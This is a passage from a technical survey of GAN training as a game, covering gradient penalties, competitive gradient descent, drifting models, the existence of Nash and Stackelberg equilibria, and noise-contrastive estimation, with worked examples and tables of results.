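Near the equilibrium at $\theta=\psi=0$, gradient training behaves like the $xy$ game at half speed. If the generator's point is to the right of the data, the discriminator learns a downward slope, which pushes the point left. The slope keeps getting steeper until the point reaches 0, so the push is strongest where the generator should stop, and the point overshoots. Even a generator that starts on the data moves off if the slope isn't zero, and the discriminator has no gradient there to flatten the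 slope.

They expect the same problem with photographs if photographs occupy only a thin surface in the space of possible images, because a discriminator can be right everywhere on that surface and its output can still slope steeply away from it. Nagarajan and Kolter had already proved in 2017 that unpenalised GANs converge if they start near equilibrium, provided the distributions have ordinary densities and some further conditions hold.

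A Wasserstein GAN with a fixed number of critic steps also fails to converge in the Dirac-GAN example, with or without a gradient penalty. The gradient penalty pulls the critic's slope towards 1, so the critic's gradient keeps moving the generator after it has matched the data. A penalty that pulls the slope towards zero works better. In this example it is $\frac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$, where $\gamma$ is the penalty's weight.

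| $\gamma$ | Eigenvalues | Near the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\pm0.5i$ | Circles forever |
| 0.1 | $-0.05\pm0.497i$ | Spirals inwards slowly |
| 1 | $-0.5$ (twice) | Approaches without rotating |
| 5 | $-0.05$ and $-4.95$ | Approaches without rotating, but slowly |

The penalty is zero at the equilibrium, so it changes the path of training but not the solution. The divergence view explains the penalty's effect the same way it did for the parallel lines. With a fully optimised discriminator, the unpenalised value jumps as soon as $\theta$ leaves 0, while the penalised value rises smoothly, here roughly as $\theta^2/(8\gamma)$. Both explanations are correct here, but only the eigenvalues describe the case where each network takes one step at a time, as in most real training.

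Mescheder and colleagues proved that, for general networks, penalising the discriminator's slope on real data alone (R1) or on generated data alone (R2) is enough for training to converge at small learning rates. The proof assumes that training starts close enough to an equilibrium where the generator matches the data exactly, and that the discriminator can detect any deviation from that equilibrium. A real GAN may not have such an equilibrium. In their experiments on ImageNet and on faces at 1024 by 1024 pixels, training without a penalty soon suffered mode collapse, while training with R1 was stable.

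### A dilemma for divergence accounts

Schäfer, Zheng and Anandkumar (2020) went further in *Implicit competitive regularization in GANs*, arguing that the joint updates are the reason GANs produce good images at all. In their argument, an unlimited discriminator can give high scores to exactly the training images and low scores to everything else. The divergence is then at its maximum for every generator, so it can't be used to compare them. Limiting the discriminator's slope avoids this, but usually relies on pixel-by-pixel distance, which can be large between two photographs that differ only by a warp too small to see.

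Arora and colleagues pointed out that a real discriminator has limited capacity. Schäfer and colleagues reply that modern networks have enough capacity to fit even random data, and that in practice discriminators approach perfect accuracy when trained long enough.

Their alternative is that simultaneous training can hold the networks at points where neither would stay if trained alone. They illustrate this with the game

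$$\min_x\max_y\; x^2+10xy+y^2.$$

For any fixed $x$, the second player can increase its payoff without limit by sending $y$ to infinity. The inner maximum is therefore always infinite, so minimising it cannot favour one $x$ over another. At $x=0$, $y=0$ gives the second player its lowest payoff, yet simultaneous gradient steps converge to $(0,0)$ with step sizes of 0.09 for $x$ and 0.01 for $y$.

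| Step size for $x$ | Step size for $y$ | Average change in distance per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.01 | × 0.96 |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | × 1.04 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | × 1.12 |

If $y$ rises above zero, the term $10xy$ pushes $x$ down strongly. Once $x$ is negative, the same term pushes $y$ back down. This correction works only if $x$ changes quickly and $y$ changes slowly. If $x$ were frozen at 0, $y$ would become seven times as large after 100 steps with a step size of 0.01.

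### The checkpoint test

To look for this effect in a real GAN, Schäfer and colleagues trained one on handwritten digits for 9,000 iterations, until its images were good, then continued from that checkpoint in two ways. When they trained both networks, the losses stayed fairly stable. When they froze the generator and trained only the discriminator, its loss dropped to nearly zero, and its outputs on 1,000 reference images moved away from their earlier values much faster than when both were trained.

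The checkpoint was therefore not a Nash equilibrium, since the discriminator could improve a great deal while the generator stayed fixed. Joint training had limited that improvement. The over-trained discriminator was also fragile. Its loss rose rapidly when the generator was trained against it for just a few iterations, while the checkpoint discriminator's loss rose only slowly under the same test. This stability was temporary, though, and joint training would also have diverged eventually.

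None of this explains why generators at the points that joint training stabilises should produce good images. Schäfer and colleagues hypothesize that a discriminator learns to detect a generator's flaw faster when the flaw is more visible to people. If so, joint training would favour generators with few visible flaws, because the discriminator would improve slowly against them, just as $y$ moves slowly because its step size is small.

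They found some evidence by stopping CIFAR-10 training at different stages and training a new discriminator against each frozen generator. All the discriminators became nearly perfect, but they learned more slowly against generators with higher Inception scores. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't test it directly, because Inception scores come from a neural network, not human judgement.

### Same objective, different updates

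If the joint updates do the work, better updates should improve a GAN without any change to its objective. Schäfer and colleagues tested this with competitive gradient descent, in which each player's step takes the other's simultaneous step into account. In the $xy$ game, it amounts to using the new positions in place of the old ones:

$$x_{\text{new}}=x-h\,y_{\text{new}},\qquad y_{\text{new}}=y+h\,x_{\text{new}}.$$

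Each step now divides the distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+h^2}$ instead of multiplying it by that factor. After 100 steps of size 0.1, the distance has shrunk to 0.61 times its starting value, whereas ordinary steps would have increased it to 1.64 times that value.

On CIFAR-10, they removed the gradient penalty from an existing Wasserstein GAN and trained it with an adaptive version of this method, without tuning the settings. This combination achieved the highest Inception score of all those they tried, about 10% above the original penalised version trained with Adam, a standard optimiser. With no limit on the critic's slope, the Wasserstein objective has no finite maximum unless the distributions match, so the run could not have been following the Wasserstein distance.

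This is the strongest result in the paper, but the method needs much more computation per step, and it was erratic with the original GAN loss when the discriminator had little or no regularisation. The result also shows only that joint updates can replace an explicit penalty, not that they explain why GANs trained in the ordinary way succeed. The new updates may also have kept the critic's slope small, in which case some other distance could still have been falling.

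### Explicit penalties that work

Schäfer and colleagues expected explicit penalties to have limited success because they depend on pixel distances. But in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) built a strong GAN, R3GAN, using two such penalties, R1 and R2. R3GAN also uses a relativistic loss, which compares the score of each generated sample with that of a real one instead of judging them separately. The team proved that training with this loss and either penalty converges if it starts near the equilibrium, under assumptions similar to those for the ordinary GAN.

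They tested four combinations on a dataset with 1,000 equally common kinds of image.

| Loss | R1 only | R1 and R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN | Diverged | 693 kinds covered |
| Relativistic GAN | Diverged | 1,000 kinds covered |

R1 alone is provably enough for convergence near the equilibrium. But training starts far from it, and the discriminator's gradient on generated samples exploded. Changing the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 100 did not help the relativistic GAN. Local convergence therefore did not predict which runs would succeed.

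The right-hand column is a problem for the strong version of the fourth view. With the same two penalties, changing the objective increased coverage from 693 kinds to all 1,000, so the objective can still matter when the updates are good.

On photographs of faces at 256 by 256 pixels, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2, an older GAN of similar size. Most of the gain seems to have come from the network architecture rather than the objective or the updates. In shorter runs, Huang and colleagues started from a stripped-down StyleGAN2 with an FID of 12.46. Their new loss improved this to 11.65, and a modern architecture then brought it to 7.05.

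### Moving samples along a field

Another way to study the updates is to follow the generated samples instead of the parameters. Huang and Zhang (2022), in *GANs as Gradient Flows that Converge*, showed that the original generator update is equivalent to two simpler operations. For each generated sample $x=G(z)$, use the discriminator to compute a slightly better position,

$$y=x+\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla D(x)}{2\,(1-D(x))}.$$

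Then hold $y$ fixed and take one gradient step to reduce the squared distance between $G(z)$ and $y$. The gradient of that distance is

$$\nabla_\theta\lVert G_\theta(z)-y\rVert^2=-\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla D(x)}{1-D(x)}\cdot\frac{\partial G_\theta(z)}{\partial\theta}=\varepsilon\,\nabla_\theta\log\big(1-D(G_\theta(z))\big),$$

which is the usual minimax gradient multiplied by $\varepsilon$. This gives a precise form to Goodfellow's cooperative reading: the discriminator supplies directions and the generator learns to follow them.

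If the discriminator is always optimal and every sample can follow its direction exactly, the JS divergence never rises and the samples' distribution converges to that of the data. Huang and Zhang proved this under conditions that include a data density that is positive everywhere. A real generator cannot move its samples independently, because they all depend on the same weights. When the proposed moves are large, the fitting step may stop partway, which can leave the samples in a distribution that is no closer to the data. Huang and Zhang suggest that this is one reason GAN training diverges. They propose fitting the set of new positions as a whole instead of matching each sample to its own target, but had not tested this.

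The same reading helps explain the non-saturating loss. *MonoFlow* (Yi, Zhu and Liu, 2023) starts from the fact that an optimal discriminator's score is the log-ratio of the data density to the generator's. If the generator is trained to raise some increasing function $h$ of that score, its samples move in the direction in which the log-ratio rises fastest, and the choice of $h$ affects only their speed.

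The speed is proportional to $D$ for the minimax loss and to $1-D$ for the non-saturating loss, the same factors as in the earlier comparison of their gradients.

Yi and colleagues proved that, in this idealised setting, the KL divergence from generator to data falls for every increasing $h$. They also generated recognisable faces with unusual choices of $h$, such as the inverse hyperbolic sine. The generator's loss therefore doesn't have to be the negative of the discriminator's, or to come from the same divergence. This may be why so many of Jolicoeur-Martineau's generator losses performed about equally well. Even a loss that pulls the discriminator's output towards the midpoint pushes samples that score below the midpoint in the usual direction.

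Yi and colleagues present their account as a replacement for the divergence view, but they also proved that for each increasing $h$, steepest descent on some f-divergence moves the samples in exactly the same way. They add that a designer does not need to know that divergence, and that the loss value in a training log does not have to equal it.

### An equilibrium without an opponent

If the discriminator's job is to supply a direction for each sample, something else could do it. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Modeling via Drifting*, replace it with a formula. Let $k(x,y)=e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert/\tau}$ measure the similarity of two samples, with $\tau$ setting how quickly it fades with distance. The drifting field at $x$ is

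$$U(x)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{data}}}[k(x,y)(y-x)]}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{data}}}[k(x,y)]}-\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_G}[k(x,y)(y-x)]}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_G}[k(x,y)]}.$$

The first term pulls a generated sample towards nearby real ones, and the second pushes it away from nearby generated ones. If the two distributions are equal, the terms cancel and the samples stop moving.

The generator then learns by regression. Each training step computes the target $G(z)+U(G(z))$, freezes it, and moves $G(z)$ towards it. This is the move-and-fit procedure of Huang and Zhang without a second network to train. Training still resembles a game in that the targets change whenever the generator does, whereas in flow matching the regression target does not depend on the network.

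The loss equals the average squared length of the field, so it measures how far the field would move the samples. Its gradient ignores the field's dependence on the generator, so even a small step is not guaranteed to lower the loss. Still, Deng and colleagues found that lower losses went with better samples.

They also tested whether the balance between the two terms matters, using a small model on ImageNet. With equal weights, the FID was 8.46. Multiplying the attraction by 1.5 raised it to 41.05, multiplying the repulsion by 1.5 raised it to 46.28, and removing the repulsion raised it to 177.14. *Kernel-Gradient Drifting Models* (2026) gives a reason for a closely related field, which can vanish under unequal weights even when the smoothed distributions differ. For example, if the attraction is 1.5 times as strong, the field vanishes when the generator's smoothed density is proportional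 to the data's raised to the power 1.5, which is too concentrated.

The best drifting model reached an FID of 1.54 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, generating each image in one step. A version that worked directly on pixels reached 1.61, compared with 2.30 for StyleGAN-XL, which needs about 18 times as much computation per image. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *One-Step Generative Modeling via Unbalanced Optimal Transport*, have since reached 1.22 with a field based on optimal transport. So one-step generation of this quality does not require an adversary.

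But Deng and colleagues could not make the method work on ImageNet without a feature encoder, a network trained beforehand to place similar images close together. They started from an older kernel-based generator, which had an FID of 214.6 in their setup. Measuring similarity in the encoder's features reduced this to 18.61, and the remaining changes, including the new form of the field, reduced it to 8.46. A better encoder reduced it to 3.36. Most of the improvement therefore came from the encoder rather than the update rule. This fits one half of the argument by Schäfer and colleagues, that image generation needs a good measure of similarity. They thought GANs get this measure from the discriminator during joint training. Drifting models instead get it from the encoder, which stays frozen.

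### When the field is zero but the distributions differ

The field is zero whenever the distributions match, but Deng and colleagues note that a zero field does not, in general, guarantee a match. *Friction-Augmented Drifting Models for Resource-Efficient Domain Translation* proves that it does for a Gaussian kernel of any one fixed width, provided the field is zero everywhere. *Identifiability and Stability of Generative Drifting in the Companion-Elliptic Kernel Family* (2026) extends the result to a wider family of kernels. It also shows that with a Gaussian kernel, tiny errors in the field can correspond to much larger errors in the fine detail of the distribution, so a nearly zero field is weaker evidence of a match than an exactly zero one.

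Training checks even less than these theorems require. As *A Unified View of Score-Based and Drifting Models* (2026) points out, a loss of zero means only that the field vanishes at the generator's own samples. In the earlier example, the data are −1 and +1 with equal probability, and the generator always produces 0. The pulls towards −1 and +1 cancel, and the generated samples do not push each other because they are all in the same place, so the loss is zero even though the generator never produces a correct sample.

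Shen and colleagues proved that such single-point solutions exist for a broad family of transport-based fields whenever the data are symmetric about the point. The field is not zero elsewhere, but the generator has no samples there to move. The example is extreme, and in a two-dimensional test by Deng and colleagues, a generator that started collapsed on one of two clusters did spread to both. It is still not known whether training drives the field to zero in general, or how quickly.

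## Does an equilibrium exist, and does training end there?

Calling GAN training a game does not establish whether an equilibrium exists, whether it is unique, or whether training reaches it. For example, the $xy$ game has exactly one equilibrium, but simultaneous gradient steps move away from it.

### When the generator can match the data

If some available generator reproduces the data distribution exactly, it forms an equilibrium with a discriminator that gives every sample the same score, as in the top-left cell of the coin table. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) prove this for the original GAN, f-divergence GANs and Wasserstein GANs in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*.

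An equilibrium in which the generator matches the data exactly has limited relevance to real training. The data are a finite training set, so a generator that matches them exactly has memorised them. Designers also restrict the generator, for example by normalising its weights, and a restricted generator may be unable to reproduce the training set. In Farnia and Ozdaglar's experiments, the estimated divergence never reached zero.

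An equilibrium does not guarantee a good generator either. In the earlier example, where the data are −1 and +1 and the discriminator's score is linear, the discriminator cannot detect a generator that always produces 0, so that generator and a constant discriminator form a Nash equilibrium.

Finite samples can also remove an equilibrium that would exist with unlimited data. *On the Nash equilibrium of moment-matching GANs for stationary Gaussian processes* (Zhang, 2022) studies random signals whose statistics stay the same when the signal shifts in time. The generator passes white noise through a filter, and the data come from one such filter, so the setting is realisable. The discriminator picks a direction and compares the average squared size of real and generated signals along it.

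With finitely many samples, the real and generated batches will differ by chance whichever filter the generator uses. The discriminator's best response is the direction in which they differ most. With that direction fixed, the generator can bring its loss to zero by choosing a filter that removes the difference there. The generator can therefore always improve, and Zhang proved that this game almost surely has no Nash equilibrium.

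Whether an equilibrium exists and training ends there depends on the family of discriminators. Zhang found a unique equilibrium when the discriminator family respects the signals' symmetry under shifts in time, and the generator at that equilibrium approaches the true one as the sample grows. Without that symmetry, some points can still approach the true generator and be nearly stable under gradient descent-ascent, even though they are not Nash equilibria.

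### A generator that is too narrow

A one-dimensional example shows what goes wrong when the generator cannot match the data even with unlimited samples. The data follow $N(0,4)$, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4, so their standard deviation is 2. The generator is $G(z)=wz+u$, where $z$ is standard Gaussian noise and $|w|\le 1$. It can produce any mean but no standard deviation above 1.

The closest available distribution in Wasserstein distance is $N(0,1)$. In one dimension, the optimal transport plan keeps points in order, so it pairs the data point $2z$ with the generated point $z$. The average distance between them is $\mathbb{E}|z|=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.798$.

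The data have more mass than the generator in the tails and less in the middle. The critic should therefore rise away from the centre on both sides as steeply as its slope limit allows, which gives $h(x)=|x|$. Its average is 1.596 on the data and 0.798 on the generated samples. The difference, 0.798, equals the Wasserstein distance, so $|x|$ is a best response to this generator.

Now freeze the critic and shift the generator's mean to $u$. The generator's loss becomes $1.596-\mathbb{E}|z+u|$.

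| Generator's mean | Loss against the frozen critic | True Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.798 | 0.798 |
| 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.896 |
| 1 | 0.429 | 1.167 |
| 3 | −1.405 | 3.001 |

The critic gives higher scores to samples further from zero, so the generator lowers its loss by moving away from zero in either direction. The optimal transport plan now pairs $2z$ with $z+u$, at an average distance of $\mathbb{E}|z-u|$, which by symmetry equals $\mathbb{E}|z+u|$. The frozen loss is therefore exactly 1.596 minus the true distance, so any decrease in the loss comes with an equal increase in the generator's distance from the data.

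The gradient at $u=0$ doesn't show this, because both curves have zero slope there, as the envelope theorem requires. But near that point the frozen loss is about $0.798-0.399u^2$ and the true distance is about $0.798+0.399u^2$. The best generator is therefore at a minimum of the distance but a local maximum of the loss it trains on.

So $N(0,1)$ and $|x|$ are not a Nash equilibrium. In any other candidate pair, the critic would have to be a best response to the generator. Because the data are more spread out than the samples from any generator in this family, the data density is higher than the generated density everywhere except on one interval. The best critic has slope −1 to the left of that interval and +1 to the right, and Farnia and Ozdaglar show that it is convex (bowl-shaped) in between. Its average over the generator's samples is therefore a convex function of $u$ that rises without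 limit in both directions. The generator's loss is a constant minus this average, so it has no minimum. Any generator's loss can be lowered by shifting its mean, so no Nash equilibrium exists.

They proved similar results in higher dimensions for Gaussian data and a linear generator that cannot stretch the noise in any direction. These results cover a GAN based on squared transport distance. They also cover the original GAN and the standard f-GANs if the discriminator is unrestricted and the noise has the same dimension as the data. The mechanism is the same. When the data follow $N(0,4)$ and the generator produces $N(0,1)$, the original GAN's optimal discriminator outputs 0.33 at $x=0$ and 0.94 at $x=3$, so the generator again gains by moving outwards.

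However, an equilibrium can exist even when the generator is imperfect. Suppose the data are $N(0,0.25)$ and the restriction is $|w|\ge 1$, so the generator is too wide instead of too narrow. The best generator is again $N(0,1)$, but the best critic is now $-|x|$, which is highest at the centre. With the critic frozen, shifting the generator's mean to 1 raises its loss from 0.399 to 0.768, and the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Real GANs may often be closer to the narrow case, since mode collapse is a common failure.

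### Freezing the discriminator in trained GANs

Farnia and Ozdaglar also looked for this behaviour in image GANs. They trained a Wasserstein GAN with clipped weights, a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty, and an ordinary GAN with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer of the discriminator can stretch its input. They trained each one on handwritten digits and on celebrity faces for 200,000 generator iterations, then froze the discriminator and trained only the generator for another 10,000.

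The generator's loss could not have fallen at a Nash equilibrium, but in all six experiments it fell rapidly from the start, and the images completely lost their quality.

This complements the checkpoint test by Schäfer and colleagues, who froze the generator and found that the discriminator could still improve a great deal. Neither network in these trained GANs was at its best response, and good images depended on both continuing to train. The experiments show that training had not stopped at an equilibrium, but not whether one existed for these networks. They also show that a generator can lower its loss substantially without improving its samples.

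### Letting the generator randomise

A game with no equilibrium in single choices can have one when the players randomise over their choices, which is called playing mixed strategies. In the Gaussian example, the generator player can pick a new generator for every sample, with $w=1$ and a mean $u$ drawn from $N(0,3)$. Each generator is too narrow, but the mixture has variance $1+3=4$ and matches the data exactly. The mixture and a constant critic form an equilibrium.

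Arora and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks in 2017. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains the argument using a finite game. If the discriminator has $n$ options, a mixture of roughly $\log n/\varepsilon^2$ generators can come within $\varepsilon$ of the best guarantee any mixture can offer. Squaring $n$ only doubles the number of generators needed. If generators can also come close to producing any single point, a mixture of moderate size can fool every discriminator in the limited class to within $\varepsilon$.

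One larger network can then generate the whole mixture by using part of its noise to select a component. In the Gaussian example, this generator is $z_1+\sqrt3\,z_2$, which has a standard deviation of 2 and breaks the restriction that removed the equilibrium. Mixed strategies therefore restore the equilibrium by making the generator more powerful, but the result gives no reason to expect gradient training to find the mixture.

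In *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks*, Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues (2018) point out that real networks form a finite game. A computer stores each weight with limited precision, so a given architecture has an enormous but finite number of possible settings. A mixed equilibrium therefore exists for these networks, without assuming unlimited capacity.

Mixing also removes the local equilibria that are not global ones. Gradient descent on a single network can get stuck if every nearby network is worse, but a player with a mixed strategy can shift a little probability to a better network, however different its weights are.

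Finding that better network is the hard part. Oliehoek and colleagues therefore settle for a resource-bounded equilibrium, where neither player can find an improvement with the computation it is allowed. Their method keeps a growing collection of generators and discriminators and solves the small game between them exactly. It then trains a new network against each side's current mixture, adds the new networks if they do better, and repeats until they no longer do. The resulting mixtures were less prone to mode collapse than ordinary GANs, and new opponents found them harder to exploit.

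### Letting the generator move first

One can also keep a single generator and change the definition of a solution. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits first and the other responds optimally. If the generator goes first, the critic responds to any change in the generator, so it no longer matters that the generator could gain against a frozen critic. The generator $N(0,1)$ with the critic $|x|$ is then a solution, since no other generator achieves a loss below 0.798 once the critic has responded.

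A Stackelberg solution is a generator that minimises $\max_D V(G,D)$, which became the JS divergence for the original GAN and is the Wasserstein distance here. Finding a Stackelberg solution is therefore the same problem that the divergence view describes.

Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) adopt the Stackelberg form for games of this kind in their textbook, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*. They prove that the Stackelberg and Nash equilibria of a zero-sum game coincide when the game has the same value whichever player moves first, but they say the two values usually differ in the problems they consider.

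In the Gaussian example, the value is 0 if the critic commits first and 0.798 if the generator does. A constant critic guarantees a payoff of 0. No critic can guarantee more, because its average payoff against the mixture of generators above is 0, so its payoff against at least one of them is 0 or less. The gap between the two values is another proof that the game has no Nash equilibrium in single networks.

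For large networks, nobody can check whether a generator is the best of all possible ones. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020) therefore defined a local version, the local minimax point. There, the discriminator cannot gain by a small change, and the generator cannot gain by a small change once the discriminator has made a small response. A game between two numbers shows how this differs from a Nash equilibrium:

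$$\min_x\max_y\; -x^2+4xy-y^2.$$

If $y$ is fixed at 0, the first player gains by moving $x$ in either direction, so $(0,0)$ is not a Nash equilibrium. But the second player's best response to any $x$ is $y=2x$, which makes the objective $3x^2$. The first player therefore does worse by moving away from 0 once $y$ responds.

### Letting the discriminator respond a little

Farnia and Ozdaglar proposed a compromise between Nash and Stackelberg, in which the discriminator may respond but pays for moving far from its current setting. They replace the value function with

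$$V^{\text{prox}}(G,D)=\max_{\tilde D}\;V(G,\tilde D)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\tilde D-D\rVert^2,$$

and call a Nash equilibrium of this new game a proximal equilibrium. The norm measures how much the slopes of the two discriminators differ, on average over the data. As $\lambda$ grows towards infinity the discriminator can't respond at all, which gives back the Nash equilibrium. At $\lambda=0$ it responds freely, which gives the Stackelberg solution.

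The Gaussian example is especially simple if the transport cost is half the squared distance. For a generator with $w=1$ and mean $u$, the loss against the frozen optimal critic is $\frac12-\frac12u^2$, so the generator gains by moving. If the critic responds fully, the loss is $\frac12+\frac12u^2$. With $\lambda=1$, that response incurs a penalty of $\frac12u^2$, which leaves a loss of at least $\frac12$ at every $u$, so the generator no longer gains by moving.

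Farnia and Ozdaglar proved that proximal equilibria exist for GANs based on squared distance if the set of optimal discriminators is convex, as it is here. Their theorem for the ordinary Wasserstein distance also requires every data point to move at least some minimum distance. In the Gaussian example the data point at 0 does not move, so the theorem does not apply. For any $\lambda$ above zero, a small enough shift still lowers the generator's proximal loss, so although the new definition covers more games than Nash's, it does not cover all of them.

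When they repeated the six image experiments with this objective and $\lambda=0.1$, the loss and the images changed little in five of them. In the sixth, the gradient-penalty GAN on faces, the loss fell about a third as far as before. They also trained GANs on the proximal objective from the start. On CIFAR-10 this raised the Inception score of a spectrally normalised GAN from 5.12 to 5.72, and that of a small weight-clipped GAN from 4.16 to 4.56. But proximal training took 20 discriminator steps per generator step, compared with 5 in the ordinary runs, so some of the gain may have come from the extra discriminator training.

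### Whether training gets there

Heusel and colleagues (2017) gave one of the best-known convergence results for GANs. Their method gives the two networks separate learning rates. The theorem assumes that both rates shrink during training and that the generator's becomes negligible compared with the discriminator's. For each fixed generator, the discriminator must settle at a locally stable response that changes smoothly with the generator. The generator must also have a stable point when the discriminator keeps to that response. If the updates stay bounded, training that starts close enough converges.

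The two-number game above shows why the relative speeds matter. Near $(0,0)$, each step multiplies the distance by the following factor on average:

| Step size for $x$ | Step size for $y$ | Average change in distance per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | × 0.96 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | × 1.04 |

Training can converge when the second player, which has the discriminator's role, learns faster than the first. But in the game that Schäfer and colleagues used, training converged only when the second player learned more slowly, so a faster discriminator does not always make training converge.

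The two-number game meets the conditions of Heusel and colleagues' theorem, but $(0,0)$ is a local minimax point and not a Nash equilibrium of any kind, even though the paper's title describes the end point as a local Nash equilibrium. Jin and colleagues proved more generally that, as the discriminator's learning rate becomes very large relative to the generator's, the stable end points of gradient descent-ascent are the local minimax points, apart from some degenerate cases. So if a well-trained discriminator keeps up with the generator, the Stackelberg definition predicts where training can stop better than Nash's does.

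Measurements on trained networks support the same conclusion. Berard and colleagues (2020) examined the curvature of each network's loss late in training and found rotation around stable points, with the generator typically at a saddle of its own loss. Changing the generator's parameters in some directions would still have lowered that loss if the discriminator had stayed fixed, yet the GANs produced good images. Zhang cites this result as a sign that training may succeed at points that are not Nash equilibria, and calls the reason an open problem.

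All these convergence results are local. Buchanan and colleagues give a short argument that gradient descent-ascent cannot find Stackelberg equilibria in general. If the objective depends on only one player's choice, finding an equilibrium means finding the global minimum of an arbitrary function, which gradient descent is not guaranteed to do. Fast global convergence is possible if the objective is strongly convex in the minimising player's choice and strongly concave in the maximising player's, but objectives built from neural networks do not have this property.

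Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2021) proved that finding even an approximate local solution to a min-max problem can require exponentially many evaluations of the objective and its gradient, whatever the algorithm. By contrast, gradient descent on a single smooth function finds a point where the gradient is nearly zero in a manageable number of steps. The proof relies on constraints that link the two players' choices, which GAN training does not have. It also concerns the worst case, so it does not show that any particular GAN is hard to train. But it does rule out a method for min-max problems in general that is as dependable as gradient descent is for a single loss.

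In practice, engineers often decide where training ends. Lin and colleagues found unequal learning rates ineffective for their large image models. They kept a running average of the generator's weights instead, which consistently beat the latest weights by a large margin. This makes sense if the weights circle a solution, because the average of the points on a circle is its centre. Late in training, they loaded the averaged weights back into the generator after every epoch. When some runs stalled, they also replaced the discriminator with an earlier copy. They reported results from the epoch with the best FID.

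### Many generators for one distribution

A finite zero-sum game with mixed strategies can have several equilibria, but Oliehoek and colleagues note that they all have the same value, and that either player's strategy from one equilibrium also forms an equilibrium with the other player's strategy from another. It therefore doesn't matter to the players which equilibrium is chosen, though it may matter a great deal for gradient training.

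Even if only one distribution is correct, many generators can produce it. For data from $N(0,4)$, both $G(z)=2z$ and $G(z)=-2z$ match the data distribution exactly if nothing limits $w$. In two dimensions, a generator can rotate Gaussian noise by any angle before stretching it without changing the distribution of its samples.

This is the freedom that, according to Lin and colleagues, lets the generator drift during training. Their remedy is to give the noise $z$ the same number of dimensions $n$ as the data and add a transport term to the generator's loss:

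$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac1n\lVert G(z)-z\rVert^2\Big].$$

Among functions that turn Gaussian noise into the data distribution, exactly one minimizes this term. In the example above, the term equals 1 for $2z$ and 9 for $-2z$. When Lin and colleagues trained ordinary GANs on a one-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, different starting weights led to different functions. With the transport term, they got the same function every time.

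As a side effect, the term pulls the generator towards producing plain noise, because it is lowest when $G(z)=z$. The table gives the FID of their smallest ImageNet model after 20 epochs at one setting of the gradient penalty, averaged over two runs.

| Weight of the transport term | FID |
|---|---|
| 0 | 174.9 |
| 0.1 | 54.9 |
| 0.2 | 53.9 |
| 0.5 | 157.1 |

Without the term, the FID was between 172 and 178 at all three strengths of gradient penalty they tried, and they describe these runs as diverging. With the term weighted at 0.5, the results were erratic. Reducing the weight during training also improved the results considerably. After 100 epochs, the FID was 29.4 with a constant weight of 0.2, and 8.51 when the weight was gradually lowered from 0.2 to 0.01.

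Their largest one-step model of standard depth reached 3.98. With data augmentation for the discriminator and a separate classifier that steered the generator towards the right class, it reached 2.38. A 112-layer version reached 1.94.

These results are strong evidence that the term helps standard transformers, but weaker evidence that drift caused the trouble. StyleGAN-XL and R3GAN, which use convolutional networks, leave the choice of function just as free and still train well. StyleGAN-XL's FID of 2.30 is slightly better than the newer model's 2.38, although StyleGAN-XL works directly on pixels and the newer model works on compressed images.

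The transport term could also help in other ways. It gives the generator a fixed target that does not depend on the discriminator, which may be useful early in training when the discriminator's gradients are poor. It also discourages mode collapse, because a generator that stays close to $G(z)=z$ has to produce different outputs for different noise. Lowering the weight to zero by the end of training gave an FID of 8.69, almost as good as stopping at 0.01. The term may therefore help mainly by steering the generator towards one solution early in training, rather than by holding it there.

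## Is maximum likelihood itself a game?

One can write maximum likelihood as a two-player game with the same value function $V$ as a GAN's, although it has so far served as the example of training without an opponent. Several recent methods for fine-tuning image and language models start from this two-player form.

### Estimating a density by classification

The link is noise-contrastive estimation (NCE), which Gutmann and Hyvärinen introduced in *Noise-contrastive estimation* (2010). NCE trains a classifier to separate the data from noise. The noise comes from a fixed distribution $p_n$, such as a Gaussian, that is easy to sample from and has a density we can compute. The classifier contains a density model $p_\theta$, which it uses in place of the data density in the formula for the optimal discriminator:

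$$D_\theta(x)=\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_\theta(x)+p_n(x)}.$$

Training adjusts $\theta$ to increase $V$. Since $V$ is highest when $D_\theta$ is the optimal discriminator, it is highest when $p_\theta=p_{\text{data}}$. The classifier is used only to fit the density model inside it.

The method also works for models that give only relative probabilities. Turning these into true probabilities requires dividing by their sum over every possible image, which nobody can compute. NCE treats this sum as one more parameter to learn. Maximum likelihood can't do that, because scaling up all the probabilities would raise the likelihood without limit. In NCE, scaling them up also makes the noise look real, which lowers $V$.

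Gutmann and Hyvärinen's fuller account, *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (2012), compares the accuracy of the two methods. For a normalised model and a large dataset, NCE approaches the accuracy of maximum likelihood as the number of noise samples per data point grows. If the noise has the same distribution as the data, NCE's mean squared error is twice that of maximum likelihood with one noise sample per data point, and 1.1 times with ten. If the noise is nothing like the data, the classifier can separate them without learning much about either. Gutmann and Hyvärinen therefore suggested fitting a rough model first and using samples from it as the noise.

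### A frozen copy as the noise

In *On Distinguishability Criteria for Estimating Generative Models*, Goodfellow (2014) took this suggestion to its extreme by copying the model before every training step and using the frozen copy as the noise. He called this self-contrastive estimation and showed that its expected gradient equals half the log-likelihood gradient.

Write $p_c$ for the frozen copy. The two logarithms in $V$ have the derivatives

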